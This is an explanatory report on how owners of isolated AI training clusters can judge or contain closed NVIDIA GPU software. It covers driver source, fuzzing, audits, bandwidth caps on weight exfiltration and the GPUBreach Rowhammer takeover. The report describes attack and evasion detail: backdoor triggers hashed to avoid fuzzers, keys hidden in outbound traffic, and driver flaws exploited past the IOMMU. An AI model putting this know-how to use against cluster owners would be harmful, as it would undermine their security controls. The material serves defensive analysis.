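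But most of the work in a training job never passes through the kernel module. The module sets up a channel between the program and the GPU, and libcuda then submits its commands directly, because going through the kernel each time would be slow. The module's source therefore doesn't show an owner what libcuda has the GPU compute. Since libcuda runs inside the training program, it can also read whatever that program can, including the model weights. Someone who fears theft or quiet corruption of a model would probably learn more from libcuda's source than from the module's.

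### Building and signing the module in an isolated cluster

NVIDIA's installer includes precompiled open modules. An owner who accepts them is running NVIDIA's binary, even if they have read the source. To run their own build, they have to leave those modules out.

NVIDIA's documentation describes how to compile the kernel modules from source. On a connected machine, an administrator downloads the driver installer and the source archive with exactly the same version, then carries both through the checkpoint. Inside the cluster, the administrator removes the old driver and runs the installer with an option that installs everything except the kernel modules. The administrator then compiles the modules for the cluster's Linux kernel and installs them. Unlike NCCL, which needs NVIDIA's closed compiler, the modules can be compiled with ordinary open-source compilers.

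The owner can also sign the result. Linux can refuse to load any module that lacks a signature from a key it trusts. The owner creates a key pair, builds the public key into the cluster's kernel or registers it on each server, and keeps the private key on a separate machine. If the kernel trusts only the owner's key, it rejects any module the owner has not signed, including NVIDIA's precompiled one. This gives the owner a kind of control over the kernel module that NVIDIA does not offer over the GPU's firmware.

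An owner could sign the closed module too, because Linux checks only the signature and not where the code came from. But with the source, the owner can know what they are signing.

NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU does not cover the kernel module, so using a custom build does not make it fail. The server therefore has to block modules that an intruder has altered, either by checking for the owner's signature or in some other way.

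Building from source also lets an owner add protections that NVIDIA's build may lack. The developer of a modified version, *nvidia open*, reworked the modules so that they compile with the same settings as the rest of the kernel. One setting adds control-flow integrity, which checks that the program is about to jump to a function of the expected type whenever it reads the destination from memory. This makes it harder for an attacker to redirect the program by overwriting the stored address. The developer had to correct every place where NVIDIA's code mixed up these types. Another setting shuffles the layout of data structures in memory, so an attacker cannot rely on finding a value in its usual place. An outsider could not have made these changes to the core of the closed module, which NVIDIA supplies already compiled.

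The main restriction is that NVIDIA requires the kernel module, firmware and user-space driver to come from the same release. According to threedots.ovh, the company does not guarantee compatibility between different versions. An owner who wants the latest open module therefore also has to install the latest closed firmware and libcuda. To prevent accidental mismatches, NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* refers administrators to instructions for locking servers to one driver branch.

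An owner with the source code can partly work around this by comparing two releases of the module, finding the lines that fix a flaw and copying them into the older release, without changing the closed parts. This should work if the fix is entirely within the module and does not change how the module communicates with the firmware or libcuda. The owner has to test the result, because NVIDIA tests only complete releases.

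The same method could extend a GPU's life after NVIDIA stops supporting it. When Linux changes, the kernel module usually breaks first, and the owner of a Turing or later GPU can repair it. The firmware and libcuda would stay at their last versions, with any flaws NVIDIA had not fixed by then. NVIDIA has published no repairable module for the V100, which lost support earlier.

### Nova, NVK and nvdriver

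Outside developers are working on replacements for more of NVIDIA's software. One is Nova, a new driver for GPUs with a GSP, which its developers intend to succeed Nouveau on those GPUs. Nova is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

Nova's two main parts are nova-core, which starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and nova-drm, which gives programs access to the GPU. According to Rust for Linux, Nova can be much simpler than Nouveau because the details that Nouveau's developers had to work out are now in the GSP firmware. Nova's simplicity therefore depends on closed code, and a server running Nova would still load the same firmware from NVIDIA.

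Nova is still at an early stage. Its developers submitted the first code, which they called a skeleton, for Linux 6.15 in early 2025, according to It's FOSS's *Nvidia Driver Written in Rust Could Arrive With Linux Kernel 6.15*. Krummrich (2026), one of its lead developers, did not accept the changes that let nova-drm call functions in nova-core until June 2026. Support for Hopper and Blackwell had arrived by August, according to 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026). Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá*, expected some of the virtual GPU code in Linux 7.5 and the rest in 7.6 at the earliest.

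NVIDIA takes part in this work. One of its engineers, John Hubbard, has sent patches for newer GPUs, which LWN archives, and presented the project with Krummrich at a Linux conference in October 2026. In *Nova*, the abstract of that talk, Krummrich and Hubbard (2026) stress that they are developing the driver within Linux from the start. This lets other kernel developers review each change as it comes in. NVIDIA's own open modules have not had that review. The company said in 2022 that the modules' code did not follow Linux's design conventions and was not a candidate for inclusion.

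For an AI cluster, the main question is whether CUDA will run on Nova. The NVIDIA employee in the R560 thread wrote that the closed user-space driver could not run on Nouveau, and did not know whether that would ever change. The programme for the *Nova GPU Workshop* at the Linux Plumbers Conference included a session led by Hubbard on CUDA and other ways to program the GPU, which suggests interest. For production, NVIDIA still recommends its own open modules with its closed user-space driver.

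NVK is an open driver for Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and general computing that GPUs from many companies support. It replaces part of the closed user-space driver. Together with Nouveau, it lets a Vulkan program run on an NVIDIA GPU with no closed code on the main processor, except any that the program itself includes. According to daily.dev's summary of Phoronix's review of 2025, NVIDIA gave NVK's developers confidential documentation, and machine learning through Vulkan was approaching the speed of CUDA.

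That could suit a site that only runs finished models, since some programs for running them can use Vulkan. It is less suited to training on many GPUs, because the usual software depends on CUDA and NCCL. NVK's developers sometimes need closed code too. James (2026) reported in *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support* that they added NVIDIA's image-upscaling technology by importing precompiled CUDA binaries from NVIDIA.

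A project called nvdriver takes the opposite approach, replacing the main kernel module but keeping NVIDIA's closed user-space driver, so existing CUDA programs run without changes. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that nvdriver's developers used AI to help reverse engineer NVIDIA's software, and that version 0.2 came out on December 1, 2026. The project aims to support nine generations of GPUs, from Maxwell to Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Its developers have tested the V100 most thoroughly.

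Owners of newer GPUs can already get an open module from NVIDIA, so nvdriver matters most for GPUs without a GSP. It gives their owners readable code for work that NVIDIA's closed module does. It is still experimental, and few operators would run a valuable cluster on it today. NVIDIA's ban on reverse engineering may also worry a company's lawyers. But if AI tools can reconstruct a kernel module, withholding source code will protect a manufacturer's secrets less than it used to.

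None of these projects has removed closed code from an ordinary CUDA training server. Nova and nvdriver replace a module whose source NVIDIA already publishes for current GPUs, and NVK does not run CUDA programs.

### AMD and OpenBMC

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs for AI, has opened more of its software. Its kernel driver is part of Linux, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, including the compiler, the runtime that programs use to reach the GPU, and the main mathematical libraries. An owner of AMD GPUs can therefore read and rebuild most of the code that runs inside a training job, while on NVIDIA's GPUs that code is largely closed.

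AMD's firmware is still mostly closed. The driver loads binary files onto several processors inside the GPU, and a security processor checks AMD's signature on them. An owner who chose AMD to be able to read the code could read much more of it than with NVIDIA, but the readable code would end at about the same point, the firmware on the GPU. They would also have to move their software from CUDA to ROCm, which can take a lot of work if they have written their own GPU routines.

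OpenBMC, a version of Linux for BMCs that several large technology companies develop together, shows that manufacturers can open firmware too. Its source is especially valuable to an owner who fears sabotage, because a BMC has so much control over a server. However, server makers often add closed parts. A board may also accept only firmware signed by its maker, in which case the owner can read and build the public code but cannot install the result. An owner who wants to use their own build should ask for the complete source and a way to install their own key before buying servers.

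### Flaws in open code

Critics of this view object that published code has flaws too. NVIDIA's open modules need security updates like any other driver. Debian lists two vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-23279 and CVE-2025-23286, as fixed in one update of its package for these modules, from version 535.247.01 to 535.261.03. Publishing source code also does not ensure that anyone capable will read it, since GPU drivers are large and few people have the expertise to understand them.

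Supporters reply that owners can find and repair flaws in code they can read. When Debian updates a package, it publishes a comparison of the old and new versions that shows every changed line. The owner of an isolated cluster can study the comparison before letting the update in, and can have a specialist or an AI model check it for anything suspicious. When NVIDIA updates the GSP firmware, the owner gets only a new binary and any notes NVIDIA publishes about it.

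The way NVIDIA publishes its code makes such reviews harder. Open-source developers usually record each change separately, with a note on its purpose. NVIDIA develops its driver internally, for several operating systems, and publishes a snapshot with each release. A reviewer therefore sees all the changes since the last release at once and must work out which lines belong to the same change. Outsiders can submit fixes, but NVIDIA may reject or modify them, and includes those it accepts only in a later release.

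Owners can repair their own copy without waiting for that, but they then have to maintain the change through every later release. heise online's *Nvidia prefers open source Linux kernel drivers from now on* reported that even some Linux distributors were reluctant to build NVIDIA's open driver into their standard kernels because of the extra maintenance. A large AI company could afford a few kernel specialists, while a smaller operator would probably depend on a distributor such as Red Hat or Canonical.

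Attackers can also read the published changes and work out how to exploit servers that still run the old version. NVIDIA released version 535.261.03 on July 17, 2025, and the changelog in Debian 12's package is dated December 20. During those five months, anyone could compare the old and new versions to look for the repaired flaws. An intruder would first need a way into an isolated cluster, but a disloyal employee might already have access.

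## The view that outsiders can examine closed binaries well enough

Specialists can also compare two releases of a program without seeing its source. People who hold this view think that this and several other ways of studying closed software work well enough that owners don't need the source.

One argument for this view is that servers run binaries, not source code. A mistake or malicious change can enter when a compiler turns source code into machine code, and someone reading only the source would miss it. Outsiders who test the finished binary are testing what the server will run. The owner of an isolated cluster can then compare hashes to confirm that the cluster runs the exact file the outsiders tested.

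Owners can also share the work of examining binaries. Every DGX B300 takes the same firmware package, so when a researcher finds a flaw and NVIDIA fixes it, all owners benefit, including those without their own experts. NVIDIA encourages researchers to report flaws and thanks them on a page of its website. Among the flaws with 2026 numbers, it credits Alex Matrosov with four, and Markus Halvorsen and Elad Luz of Oasis Security with one. The page lists only the flaws' numbers, so readers have to check NVIDIA's security bulletins to learn which ones were in closed software.

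### Reading and comparing machine code

A disassembler lists a binary's machine instructions in readable form, such as "add these two values" or "jump to this address if the result is zero". A decompiler reconstructs approximate source code in a language such as C. The original names are usually lost, so a variable the programmer called "temperature_limit" might come back as "v17". The reviewer has to work out its purpose from how the program uses it.

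A reviewer looking for sabotage that starts on a set date could find every place where the program reads the clock, then trace how it uses the result. This is manageable in a small program, but the GSP firmware that came with NVIDIA's first open modules was 39 MB, about a quarter of it executable code. The GSP is a RISC-V processor, whose instructions are normally two or four bytes long, so the reviewer would have more than two million instructions to examine.

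A reviewer can read less code by comparing a new release with an older version. A comparison tool matches functions in the two binaries by their structure, such as how many branches they contain and which other functions they call, and the reviewer reads only the functions that don't match. This suits an isolated cluster, whose owner can hold a new release at the checkpoint while someone studies it. However, if the manufacturer has switched compilers, nearly every function may look different even though the program behaves as before. A comparison also can't reveal hidden code that was already in the older version.

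AI models can now do part of this work. The developers of the unofficial nvdriver used AI to help them understand NVIDIA's closed driver code well enough to replace some of it. This is good evidence that AI can help explain a binary, but less direct evidence that it can find flaws. A model can easily flag dangerous-looking code that no input ever reaches, so someone has to confirm each finding by triggering the fault.

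Commercial reviewers also use AI. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the security company's experts sort through AI-assisted findings before customers receive them. Cheaper analysis would help owners most with the repetitive work of examining each new release, and it would help attackers in the same way.

### Fuzzing NVIDIA's closed libraries

Fuzzing finds faults without anyone having to understand the code first. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, such as image files. A program called a fuzzer makes altered copies, runs the software on each one and watches for crashes. A good fuzzer also records which branches of the software's code each input reached. It keeps the inputs that reached a new branch and alters them further, so it gradually reaches deeper into the code.

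Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, applied this method to CUDA software. Both work at NVIDIA, but they tested the official pre-built versions of its closed libraries and published their tool, so outsiders can repeat the tests. They ran it on 14 programs, of which nine were open source and the other five each called one of NVIDIA's closed libraries.

They found 43 previously unknown bugs, 19 of them in the closed libraries. Developers had fixed 40 of the 43 by the time the paper appeared. The other three were in cuDNN, whose developers had reproduced them but not yet released a fix.

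| Closed library | Purpose | What the fuzzer altered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvJPEG2000 | JPEG 2000 images | Image files | 9 |
| nvTIFF | TIFF images | Image files | 5 |
| cuDNN | Neural-network operations | Six numbers that set the size of a convolution | 3 |
| nvJPEG | JPEG images | Image files | 2 |
| cuBLAS | Matrix arithmetic | Four numbers | 0 |

Sixteen of the 19 bugs were in image libraries, which a cluster that trains models on text may never load. The other three, in cuDNN, are more relevant to AI. Two were reads of memory that the program had not yet written to. The third was a data race, in which several threads use the same memory without proper coordination, so the result can depend on which thread gets there first.

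Many GPU faults don't cause a crash. A program that reads slightly past the end of its data may continue with a wrong value. The fuzzing tool cuFuzz therefore reruns selected inputs under NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks memory accesses on the GPU. Without these GPU checks, it found at most 11 of the 43 bugs.

Measuring which branches an input reached is harder in a closed library because testers can't compile counters into it, as they can with source code. For the closed libraries, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis used NVBit, a tool that inserts counters into GPU code as it loads. Guided by these counters, the fuzzer reached between 9% and 289% more GPU code transitions than it did without them.

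They had no such counters for the part of each closed library that runs on the main processor, which reads the input and determines what the GPU does. The fuzzer still found three bugs in that part, each of which crashed the program, but an error there that didn't cause a crash could easily have been missed.

The results also give the number of transitions the fuzzer reached, but not the share of each library it tested. For cuBLAS, the fuzzer varied only four numbers in a single matrix multiplication test program, while the binary, which included the library, was 465 MB. Finding no bugs in a few days of such tests is weak evidence that the whole library is sound.

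cuFuzz may also miss data races that depend on exact timing, as Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis acknowledge. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and cuFuzz treats two runs as identical if the threads took the same branches but in a different order. All five data races it found recurred reliably.

GPU fuzzing is also slow, usually only tens of runs per second, because CUDA takes a long time to start. Recording GPU coverage cut the speed by a further 67% on inputs that reached the GPU. The full set of experiments took 8,064 GPU-hours, and the most successful configuration found 36 of the 43 bugs.

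Testers who have the source can avoid the slow start. In *CuFuzz*, a separate tool despite the name, Singh, Na and colleagues (2026) translated CUDA programs into ordinary CPU programs. They found 67 hangs and 55 crashes in widely used benchmark programs. Their method has to compile each program from source, so an owner could not use it on cuBLAS or cuDNN.

Neither tool tests drivers or firmware. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis mention another fuzzer, Moneta, for GPU drivers. GPU firmware is harder to test because an outsider cannot insert counters into a signed image without breaking the signature.

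### Inferring how the H100 works from its open parts

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to learn how the H100's confidential mode works, even though most of it is closed. They used a server with eight H100s and assigned one GPU to a protected virtual machine, whose memory the server's administrators cannot read. They tested two such machines, one with NVIDIA driver 550.54.15 and the other with 570.86.15.

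The researchers summed up their approach in their conference slides as "Infer the unknown from the known". They started with the parts they could read. They added logging to NVIDIA's open kernel modules to see which of the GPU's processors the driver contacted and when. The closed user-space driver uses OpenSSL, an open-source cryptography library, so they substituted a modified copy that recorded each call. They then checked their conclusions against NVIDIA's patents.

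The researchers extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit, which let them name the logged commands that the driver had sent to the GSP.

The researchers also measured how much of the GPU an attacker could see from the server. Their register scan made about 4.2 million reads in each mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads, or roughly 333,000, returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 locations still did, so the protection is extensive. But an outsider cannot tell whether a register that returns zero is hidden or doesn't exist. The scan also only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones an attacker could change.

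The largest part of the study concerns data moving between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. An attacker in control of the server could watch the connection the data crosses and read the memory where it is held temporarily on the way. The driver and GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect different kinds of traffic. The researchers identified six data paths and assessed whether each kept its data secret and unaltered.

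| Data path | Secrecy | Protection from tampering | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands between driver and GSP | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk | Commands encrypted, but most accompanying details readable |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Possible weakness, low risk | No problem seen | Timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Possible weakness, low risk | No problem seen | Reports encrypted, but a position marker visible |
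| Unified memory, shared by CPU and GPU programs | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk | Some queue data and signals unprotected |
| Erasing GPU memory before reuse | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk | Commands readable, and completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown | CUDA runtime and user-space driver closed |

The researchers timed all 4,394 memory transfers during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An attacker who watched the timing could therefore guess at the size of a transfer but not read its contents. The researchers suggest making every transfer request take the same time, or adding random delays.

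On the unified-memory path, an attacker could alter the unprotected queue data to point the GPU at different commands. But the GPU checks a signature on the commands, so it should refuse any the attacker had changed. On the erasing path, the commands are also signed, but an attacker could tamper with the signal that reports the job as finished. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

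CUDA is marked unknown because the user-space driver and the CUDA runtime handle the critical steps themselves. In logs from the open modules, the researchers saw the user-space driver collect two sets of keys when a program started, and with the modified OpenSSL they saw it use them. But they could not see how the closed code protected the data and commands it then sent to the GPU. They list five kinds of data that would need protection: the user's data, the GPU program itself, its arguments, its launch settings and the command queues. For each, they describe a protection NVIDIA might have built, which they call speculation.

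The researchers could not assess the path that carries user data, which matters most to many owners because that data includes training data and model weights. They found no flaw in the path, and "unknown" means only that their method could not reach it.

The study is good evidence that outsiders can find real weaknesses without NVIDIA's help, but it also supports the argument for access to the source code. Gu and colleagues could assess five of the six paths because they could read and modify kernel modules NVIDIA had published. The remaining path runs mainly through code NVIDIA has kept closed.

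### Reviewing the source under a confidentiality agreement

A manufacturer can also let outsiders read its source in private. Large cloud companies have long demanded such audits from their suppliers, but according to Microsoft, the results usually reassured only the company that received them. In 2023 Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project to launch a common scheme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs, network controllers and other accelerators among the devices whose firmware needs such checks.

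The Open Compute Project approves the companies that carry out the reviews, including NCC Group, IOActive, ivision and Atredis Partners, which was one of the first three approved. IOActive (2026) points to a public report on threat modelling for SK hynix, which makes memory and drives.

Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson of NCC Group describe the process in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (2025). The manufacturer first gives the reviewer technical documents (including internal ones), circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer uses these to write or check a threat model, which describes likely attackers and what they might try.

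The review can have up to three levels, each building on the one before. In the first, reviewers look for flaws that could compromise a single component, for example by reading the source that handles incoming commands. The second covers how components interact. On one device, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment, which could have let either attack the other. The third tests resistance to physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check. NCC Group tried this on one device's signature check and soon concluded that the attack was plausible.

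The manufacturer then fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests again. The full report stays confidential, and the public gets a short signed report only if the manufacturer asks for one. A manufacturer that dislikes the results can keep them private, but it then cannot claim S.A.F.E. endorsement for that firmware. The reviewer can also refuse to issue a short report if the manufacturer withheld too much information.

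S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, so a published report may still list unfixed flaws. Buyers had to decide for themselves what a secure device should offer until January 2026, when the Open Compute Project published a set of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, firmware must now protect against rollback, the reinstallation of old versions with known flaws. Reviewers check devices against the requirements, and if a device falls short, they record whether it is still secure and why.

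This kind of review can answer questions that Gu and colleagues could only raise. For example, a reviewer with NVIDIA's register specifications could find out what the 1,042 visible registers do. But the owner of an isolated cluster sees only the short report and has to trust the reviewer's skill and independence from the manufacturer. Someone also has to confirm that the released binary was built from the source code the reviewer read. Owners with enough buying power could require, as a condition of purchase, a published report on the exact firmware version they receive.

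Government certification is a narrower kind of outside check. Corsec, a consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 has passed validation at Level 2 under FIPS 140-3, the United States standard for cryptographic modules. The certificate is useful evidence that the H100's cryptography meets published requirements, but the process does not search the whole firmware for flaws.

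### Licence terms and encrypted firmware

NVIDIA's current CUDA licence bans reverse engineering, which rules out the most direct ways of studying libcuda or cuBLAS without NVIDIA's permission. The European Union's software directive overrides such terms in some cases, for example when decompiling is the only way to make another program work with the software. Looking for security flaws is a different purpose, so an owner would need legal advice before relying on that exception.

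Other methods carry less legal risk. A basic fuzzer only runs the library, and Gu and colleagues describe watching libcuda's calls to other software rather than disassembling it. It is less clear whether inserting counters into cuDNN's GPU code, as cuFuzz does, counts as reverse engineering. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis were testing their employer's products, so they had less reason to worry about legal risk.

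The licence's ban probably deters honest researchers more than anyone else. It may well stop a university or a small security company, but it will not stop a state that wants to attack a cluster. An AI company that buys thousands of GPUs could try to negotiate an exception that lets it or a hired specialist examine the software and report flaws to NVIDIA.

Encryption, which NVIDIA introduced for some GPU firmware with the T4, is a harder barrier than a licence. Without the key, a disassembler can't recover meaningful code, and comparing two encrypted versions shows only that something has changed. Outsiders can still send commands to the running device and watch how it responds, but they won't see code that stays inactive during the test. For encrypted firmware, then, this view holds only if the manufacturer is willing to show reviewers the source.

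### Accidental and deliberate flaws

Fuzzers are good at finding accidental flaws, because programmers' mistakes often show up when a program receives odd input. But somebody who plants malicious code can choose a trigger that a fuzzer will almost never hit. If the code activates only when it reads one particular 64-bit number, a fuzzer doing 50 runs per second would take about 12 billion years to try every possible number.

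A fuzzer can do much better than blind guessing if the program checks the number one byte at a time. Each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and moves on to the next byte. A careful saboteur would compare a hash of the whole number instead, so that a nearly correct guess would look no different from any other wrong guess.

The error checks may not help even if the fuzzer hits the trigger. Compute Sanitizer looks for misuse of memory, but code can slightly change the result of a matrix multiplication, or copy a key into an ordinary message, without misusing memory. To catch a changed result, the tester would need an independent calculation to compare it with.

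Reading the binary is the better method here, because a trigger has to appear somewhere in the code even if it never fires. A reviewer who finds a comparison with an unexplained number can ask what it is for. The saboteur's best answer is to disguise the backdoor as an ordinary bug, but an outsider who reports the bug may then get it fixed without learning that it was deliberate. Looking for ordinary bugs therefore offers some protection against backdoors, although nobody can say how much.

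A determined search that finds nothing still helps an owner, because it makes crude sabotage less likely and forces a saboteur to put in more effort. Its value depends on what the search covered, so an owner should ask for the exact versions, methods and coverage as well as the number of bugs.

### Starting again with each release

Any such result covers only the versions the outsiders tested. NVIDIA's driver changed while Gu and colleagues were studying it. Earlier versions used the same key to sign the commands that erase GPU memory and for other purposes, while newer ones have a separate key for signing these commands. In the latest tests, the driver also created a second new key but never used it. The researchers guess that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the erase commands, which would close one of the leaks they found.

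NVIDIA has since moved its recommended driver branch to R595, and the B300 uses the newer Blackwell design. Some of the findings probably still apply. Gu and colleagues note that, according to NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still pass encrypted data through shared memory. An owner would have to repeat the tests to be sure.

Automated methods are the easiest to repeat. Before carrying a new version of cuDNN into the cluster, an owner could fuzz it for a day on a spare server outside, starting with the inputs that exposed bugs in the previous version. Reading a new version of the GSP firmware takes far longer.

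Follow-up reviews under S.A.F.E. concentrate on what has changed since the last endorsed version. IOActive, which sells the service, expects them to need 75–90% less code review than a full assessment. A large reduction is plausible when the manufacturer supplies a list of its changes. A manufacturer with monthly releases would still need about 12 follow-up reviews a year for each product. An owner who installs an urgent fix before its review is complete relies on the manufacturer's signature alone.

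## The view that closed code can be contained

People who favor containment assume that closed code may be malicious. They work out where it could send data and what it could damage, then use equipment that the code does not control to block as much of this as possible. Limits on what a device can reach apply to every release, so they don't have to be redone for each new one the way an outside examination of the code does.

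Containment works even if nobody outside the manufacturer understands the firmware. It also addresses several worries at once, because a barrier blocks the same route whether a spy, a careless programmer or a government is behind the code. But the owner still has to trust the barriers, so it helps if they are simple or come from a company other than the manufacturer.

### No outside network, and a limit on outbound data

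The draft SL5 standard defines two nested zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, may cover several sites but has no connection to any external network. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights of the most valuable models and every system that needs direct access to those weights. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly.

Data can leave a cluster even without a network connection, so Thiergart and colleagues also ban wireless devices and require radio shielding and power conditioning. These rules matter for closed firmware because it could in principle signal to someone nearby by varying how much power a chip draws.

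Hardware enforces the draft's cap on outbound data from the enclaves, so even an intruder who controls every server can't raise it. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the cap is one megabit per second, copying the weights out would take about three months, even if nothing else used the link. The same link could carry about 20,000 words of text per second, which is enough for many uses.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary, or moving into the enclave any systems that need a lot of data. They have not yet set a figure for the cap. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which could make training one model across several sites impractical.

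A bandwidth cap does little to protect small secrets. At one megabit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes less than a thousandth of a second to send, and a written description of a new training method takes a few seconds. The draft also calls for monitoring outbound traffic, including searching for data hidden inside ordinary messages, but a key is short enough to hide almost anywhere in that traffic.

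### A separate network for management controllers

An intruder who reaches one BMC may be able to take over its server and then move on to others. In June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance on this risk. NSA (2023) warned that attackers could use a BMC to switch off Secure Boot, alter data on attached drives and spread malicious code across a network. CISA (2023) added that organizations often overlook stronger credentials, firmware updates and network segmentation.

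The agencies ask owners to put BMCs on their own virtual network (VLAN). A VLAN shares cables and switches with other networks, but the switches keep its traffic separate. Only administrators' machines should be able to reach it, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. Owners should also secure the BMCs' passwords and settings, install updates and monitor the firmware for unexpected changes. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* also reports advice to move sensitive work to better-protected servers and not to neglect unused BMCs.

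This advice applies equally in an isolated cluster, where the likely attacker is a disloyal employee or a program that has already taken over one server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and developed nine working exploits. A separate network prevents most machines in the cluster from reaching such flaws.

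A VLAN depends on the switches' firmware, which is often closed as well. Owners who can afford it could give the BMCs their own switches and cables. Even then, the separate network would stop a malicious BMC from spreading an attack to other machines but would not protect the BMC's own server.

### Limiting memory access with the IOMMU

The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the server's memory a GPU or network card can read or write directly. When a GPU requests access to a memory address, the IOMMU looks up the address in a table that the operating system has filled in for that GPU. If the table has no entry for the address, the IOMMU blocks the request.

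The IOMMU protects the rest of the server from a GPU that runs malicious firmware. It is part of the main processor, so in a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, the IOMMU and the GPUs come from different companies. In NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, NVIDIA makes both.

There is good evidence that the IOMMU stops some real attacks. In 2026 two research teams published GDDRHammer and GeForge, attacks that let an ordinary GPU program take over the whole server, but only when the IOMMU is off. BIOS settings leave it off by default, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026), so an owner who relies on the IOMMU has to switch it on and check that it is working.

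Some traffic in AI clusters can also bypass the IOMMU. A GPU and a network card connected to the same PCIe switch can exchange data directly, without going through the main processor, unless the owner has configured the switch to prevent this. Operators often allow this direct traffic because it speeds up training, but the IOMMU doesn't check it.

The SL5 draft also separates the server from its accelerators, but it does so to protect the accelerators. Control SC-49 requires each accelerator to block the server from the parts of the accelerator's memory that hold sensitive data, even if an intruder has full control of the server. It does not require the server to protect itself from the accelerator. The draft treats the accelerator, with its manufacturer-signed firmware, as more trustworthy than the server. Someone who wants to contain closed code would worry about the accelerator at least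 as much as the server.

### Equipment from different makers

In the SL5 draft, paired encryption devices from different manufacturers protect links between sites. The first device encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result, so an attacker who knows a flaw or backdoor in one device still has to get past the other's encryption. Thiergart and colleagues take this design from an NSA practice known as the "Rule of Two".

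The draft requires two makers only for network encryptors. For other equipment, control SR-3(1) calls for a variety of suppliers "where feasible" and for other precautions where the market offers too little choice. The control doesn't mention accelerators, but they are an obvious example of limited choice, because one company dominates the market and moving software away from CUDA takes work.

Accelerators also warrant different treatment for a technical reason. Two encryptors can work in series because the second never needs the original data. Every accelerator needs its data unencrypted to compute with it, so adding another maker's accelerator would not keep the data secret from the first. The second accelerator could only help the owner check the first one's results or keep working if the first one failed.

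### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

In April 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed an attack that took over a server with the IOMMU on (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026). The attack started with an ordinary program that had no administrator rights and ran on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card for workstations and cloud servers.

The attack used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed tightly in rows. Accessing one row rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from neighboring rows until some of their bits change.

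The researchers changed bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use and are stored in GPU memory. Their program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory and make the GPU access the server's memory. The IOMMU still blocked access to most of the server's memory, but it had to leave open the areas where the GPU and its kernel driver exchange messages.

The program overwrote messages in those areas. NVIDIA's driver was designed on the assumption that only trusted parts of the GPU would write there, so it used values from the messages without checking them. A false value made the driver write data where it should not, and the researchers used this to gain full control of the server even though the IOMMU was working correctly.

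This is more worrying for an owner who distrusts the firmware than for one who only distrusts programs. The attack needed Rowhammer because it started from an ordinary program. The closed firmware on the GSP normally writes many of these messages itself, so malicious firmware could probably exploit the same driver flaws without Rowhammer.

Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver trusted data from the GPU. They recommend that the driver copy all such data to a separate area and check it before use. An owner who builds the open kernel modules could add these checks.

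It is unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed the driver. The researchers confirmed that the flaws could be exploited in versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and reported them to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. NVIDIA does not appear to have announced a driver fix since. In August 2026, members of the same team published a stronger attack that used the same route through the driver, which suggests that the flaws were still present in the version they tested. The modules' source is public, so an owner can have a specialist check the current release.

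### Which GPUs the attack affects

GPUBreach worked on GDDR6 memory with error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so the GPU can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended switching it on as the main defense. Error correction reduces the available memory by about 6% and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. The researchers found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

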